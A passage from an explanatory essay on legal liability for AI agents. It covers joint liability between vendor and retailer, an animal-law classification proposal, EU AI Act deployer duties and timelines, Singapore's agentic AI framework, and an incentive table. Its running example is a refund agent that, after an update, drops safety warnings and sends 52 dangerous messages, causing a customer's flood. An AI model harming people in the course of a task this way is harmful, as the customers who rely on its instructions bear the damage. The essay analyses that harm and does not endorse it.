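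Burgess also gives the end user the final responsibility for deciding to use the service. This is much harder to accept, because the customer could not inspect the model or see the instruction about 50 words. Rivers rejected a similar idea when he found that Moffatt did not have to double-check the chatbot.

Where two companies are both at fault for the same damage, many legal systems let the injured person recover the whole sum from either of them and leave the companies to divide the cost between them. The customer could collect £6,000 from the retailer, which would then claim the vendor's share from it. If their contract caps the vendor's liability at £1,000, the retailer bears the other £5,000, so it should check for a cap before buying the agent. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that disputes of this kind will follow from *Mobley*.

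### Agents as wild and tame animals

A proposal from Harvard would avoid much of the argument about fault by classifying AI agents the way old English law classified animals. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a bear, was liable for any harm it did, however strong the cage, while the keeper of a tame animal, such as a dog, was liable only if he knew that this particular animal was dangerous. English law still has a version of this distinction.

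Comparing AI agents to animals has the advantage that nobody ever had to decide whether a bear was a moral agent or what it intended. Courts could treat an AI agent that controls bank accounts or medical equipment as a wild animal and one that sorts email as a tame one, and companies would know in advance which risks they were taking on.

However, a bear's species never changes, while an email agent becomes far more dangerous when somebody gives it a password to the payment system. It would therefore make more sense to classify each use of an agent, including its permissions, than to classify models. The rule for tame animals also fits agents badly. A dog's first bite warns its owner before the second, but the refund agent sent 52 dangerous messages before anyone noticed the first flood. If the vendor already knew from another customer that the updated model dropped safety warnings, a court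 would have to decide whether the retailer should have known too. The rule might even discourage retailers from checking for problems, since knowing about them could make them liable.

### Duties that apply before anyone claims

The EU's AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, but it will require some deployers to do much of what Marsh did. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring but not an ordinary refund agent. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system's use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months where it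 controls them. That is a short time for a deployer that expects a lawsuit, because customers in England usually have six years to sue over damaged property.

People significantly affected by such a decision can also demand an explanation from the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A hiring company could not meet this requirement by repeating that the software gave the applicant a low score.

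Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. The transparency rules did begin on 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith notes that they cover AI that deals directly with people. A refund agent with customers in the EU should therefore already be making clear that it is not a person.

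Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance instead. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls and help users to use the agent responsibly. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, though a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care might well consider it.

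### What liability restores

Liability can give the customer her kitchen back, and it gives the retailer a reason to prevent the next flood. How good a reason depends on the rule and on how many people claim. Suppose that letting the agent write instructions for fitted products saves £2,500 a year in clerks' time but causes one £6,000 flood a year. Testing every update would cost £2,000 a year and reduce the floods to one every five years, an average of £1,200. If testing is enough to count as reasonable care, the retailer's annual gain or loss is:

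| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, every customer claims | −£3,500 | +£500 |
| Strict, every customer claims | −£3,500 | −£700 |
| Strict, one customer in three claims | +£500 | +£100 |

Under fault-based liability, the retailer tests the agent but then keeps using it, leaving customers to bear £1,200 a year in losses. Under strict liability, it would stop using the agent for these instructions. That is the better result, because testing and the remaining floods together cost more than the agent saves. But if only a third of the customers claim, the retailer does best by not testing. The two customers who blamed themselves for their floods would never have claimed. A duty to search for similar cases and tell the people affected therefore makes liability much more effective.

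Money can't undo some harms, such as a false accusation of fraud. An insurer may also pay quickly on condition that nobody discusses the case, so the customer gets £6,000 but never learns what happened.

Liability also doesn't replace the care of a clerk who, while writing the message, would have pictured somebody lying under a sink with a spanner. It can influence only the people who choose, test and instruct the agent, and only if the cost falls on them. If the retailer charged the £6,000 to the budget of the manager who approved the update, instead of to a general fund for legal claims, she would probably test the next update more carefully. But she still wouldn't be there when the agent answered a customer.
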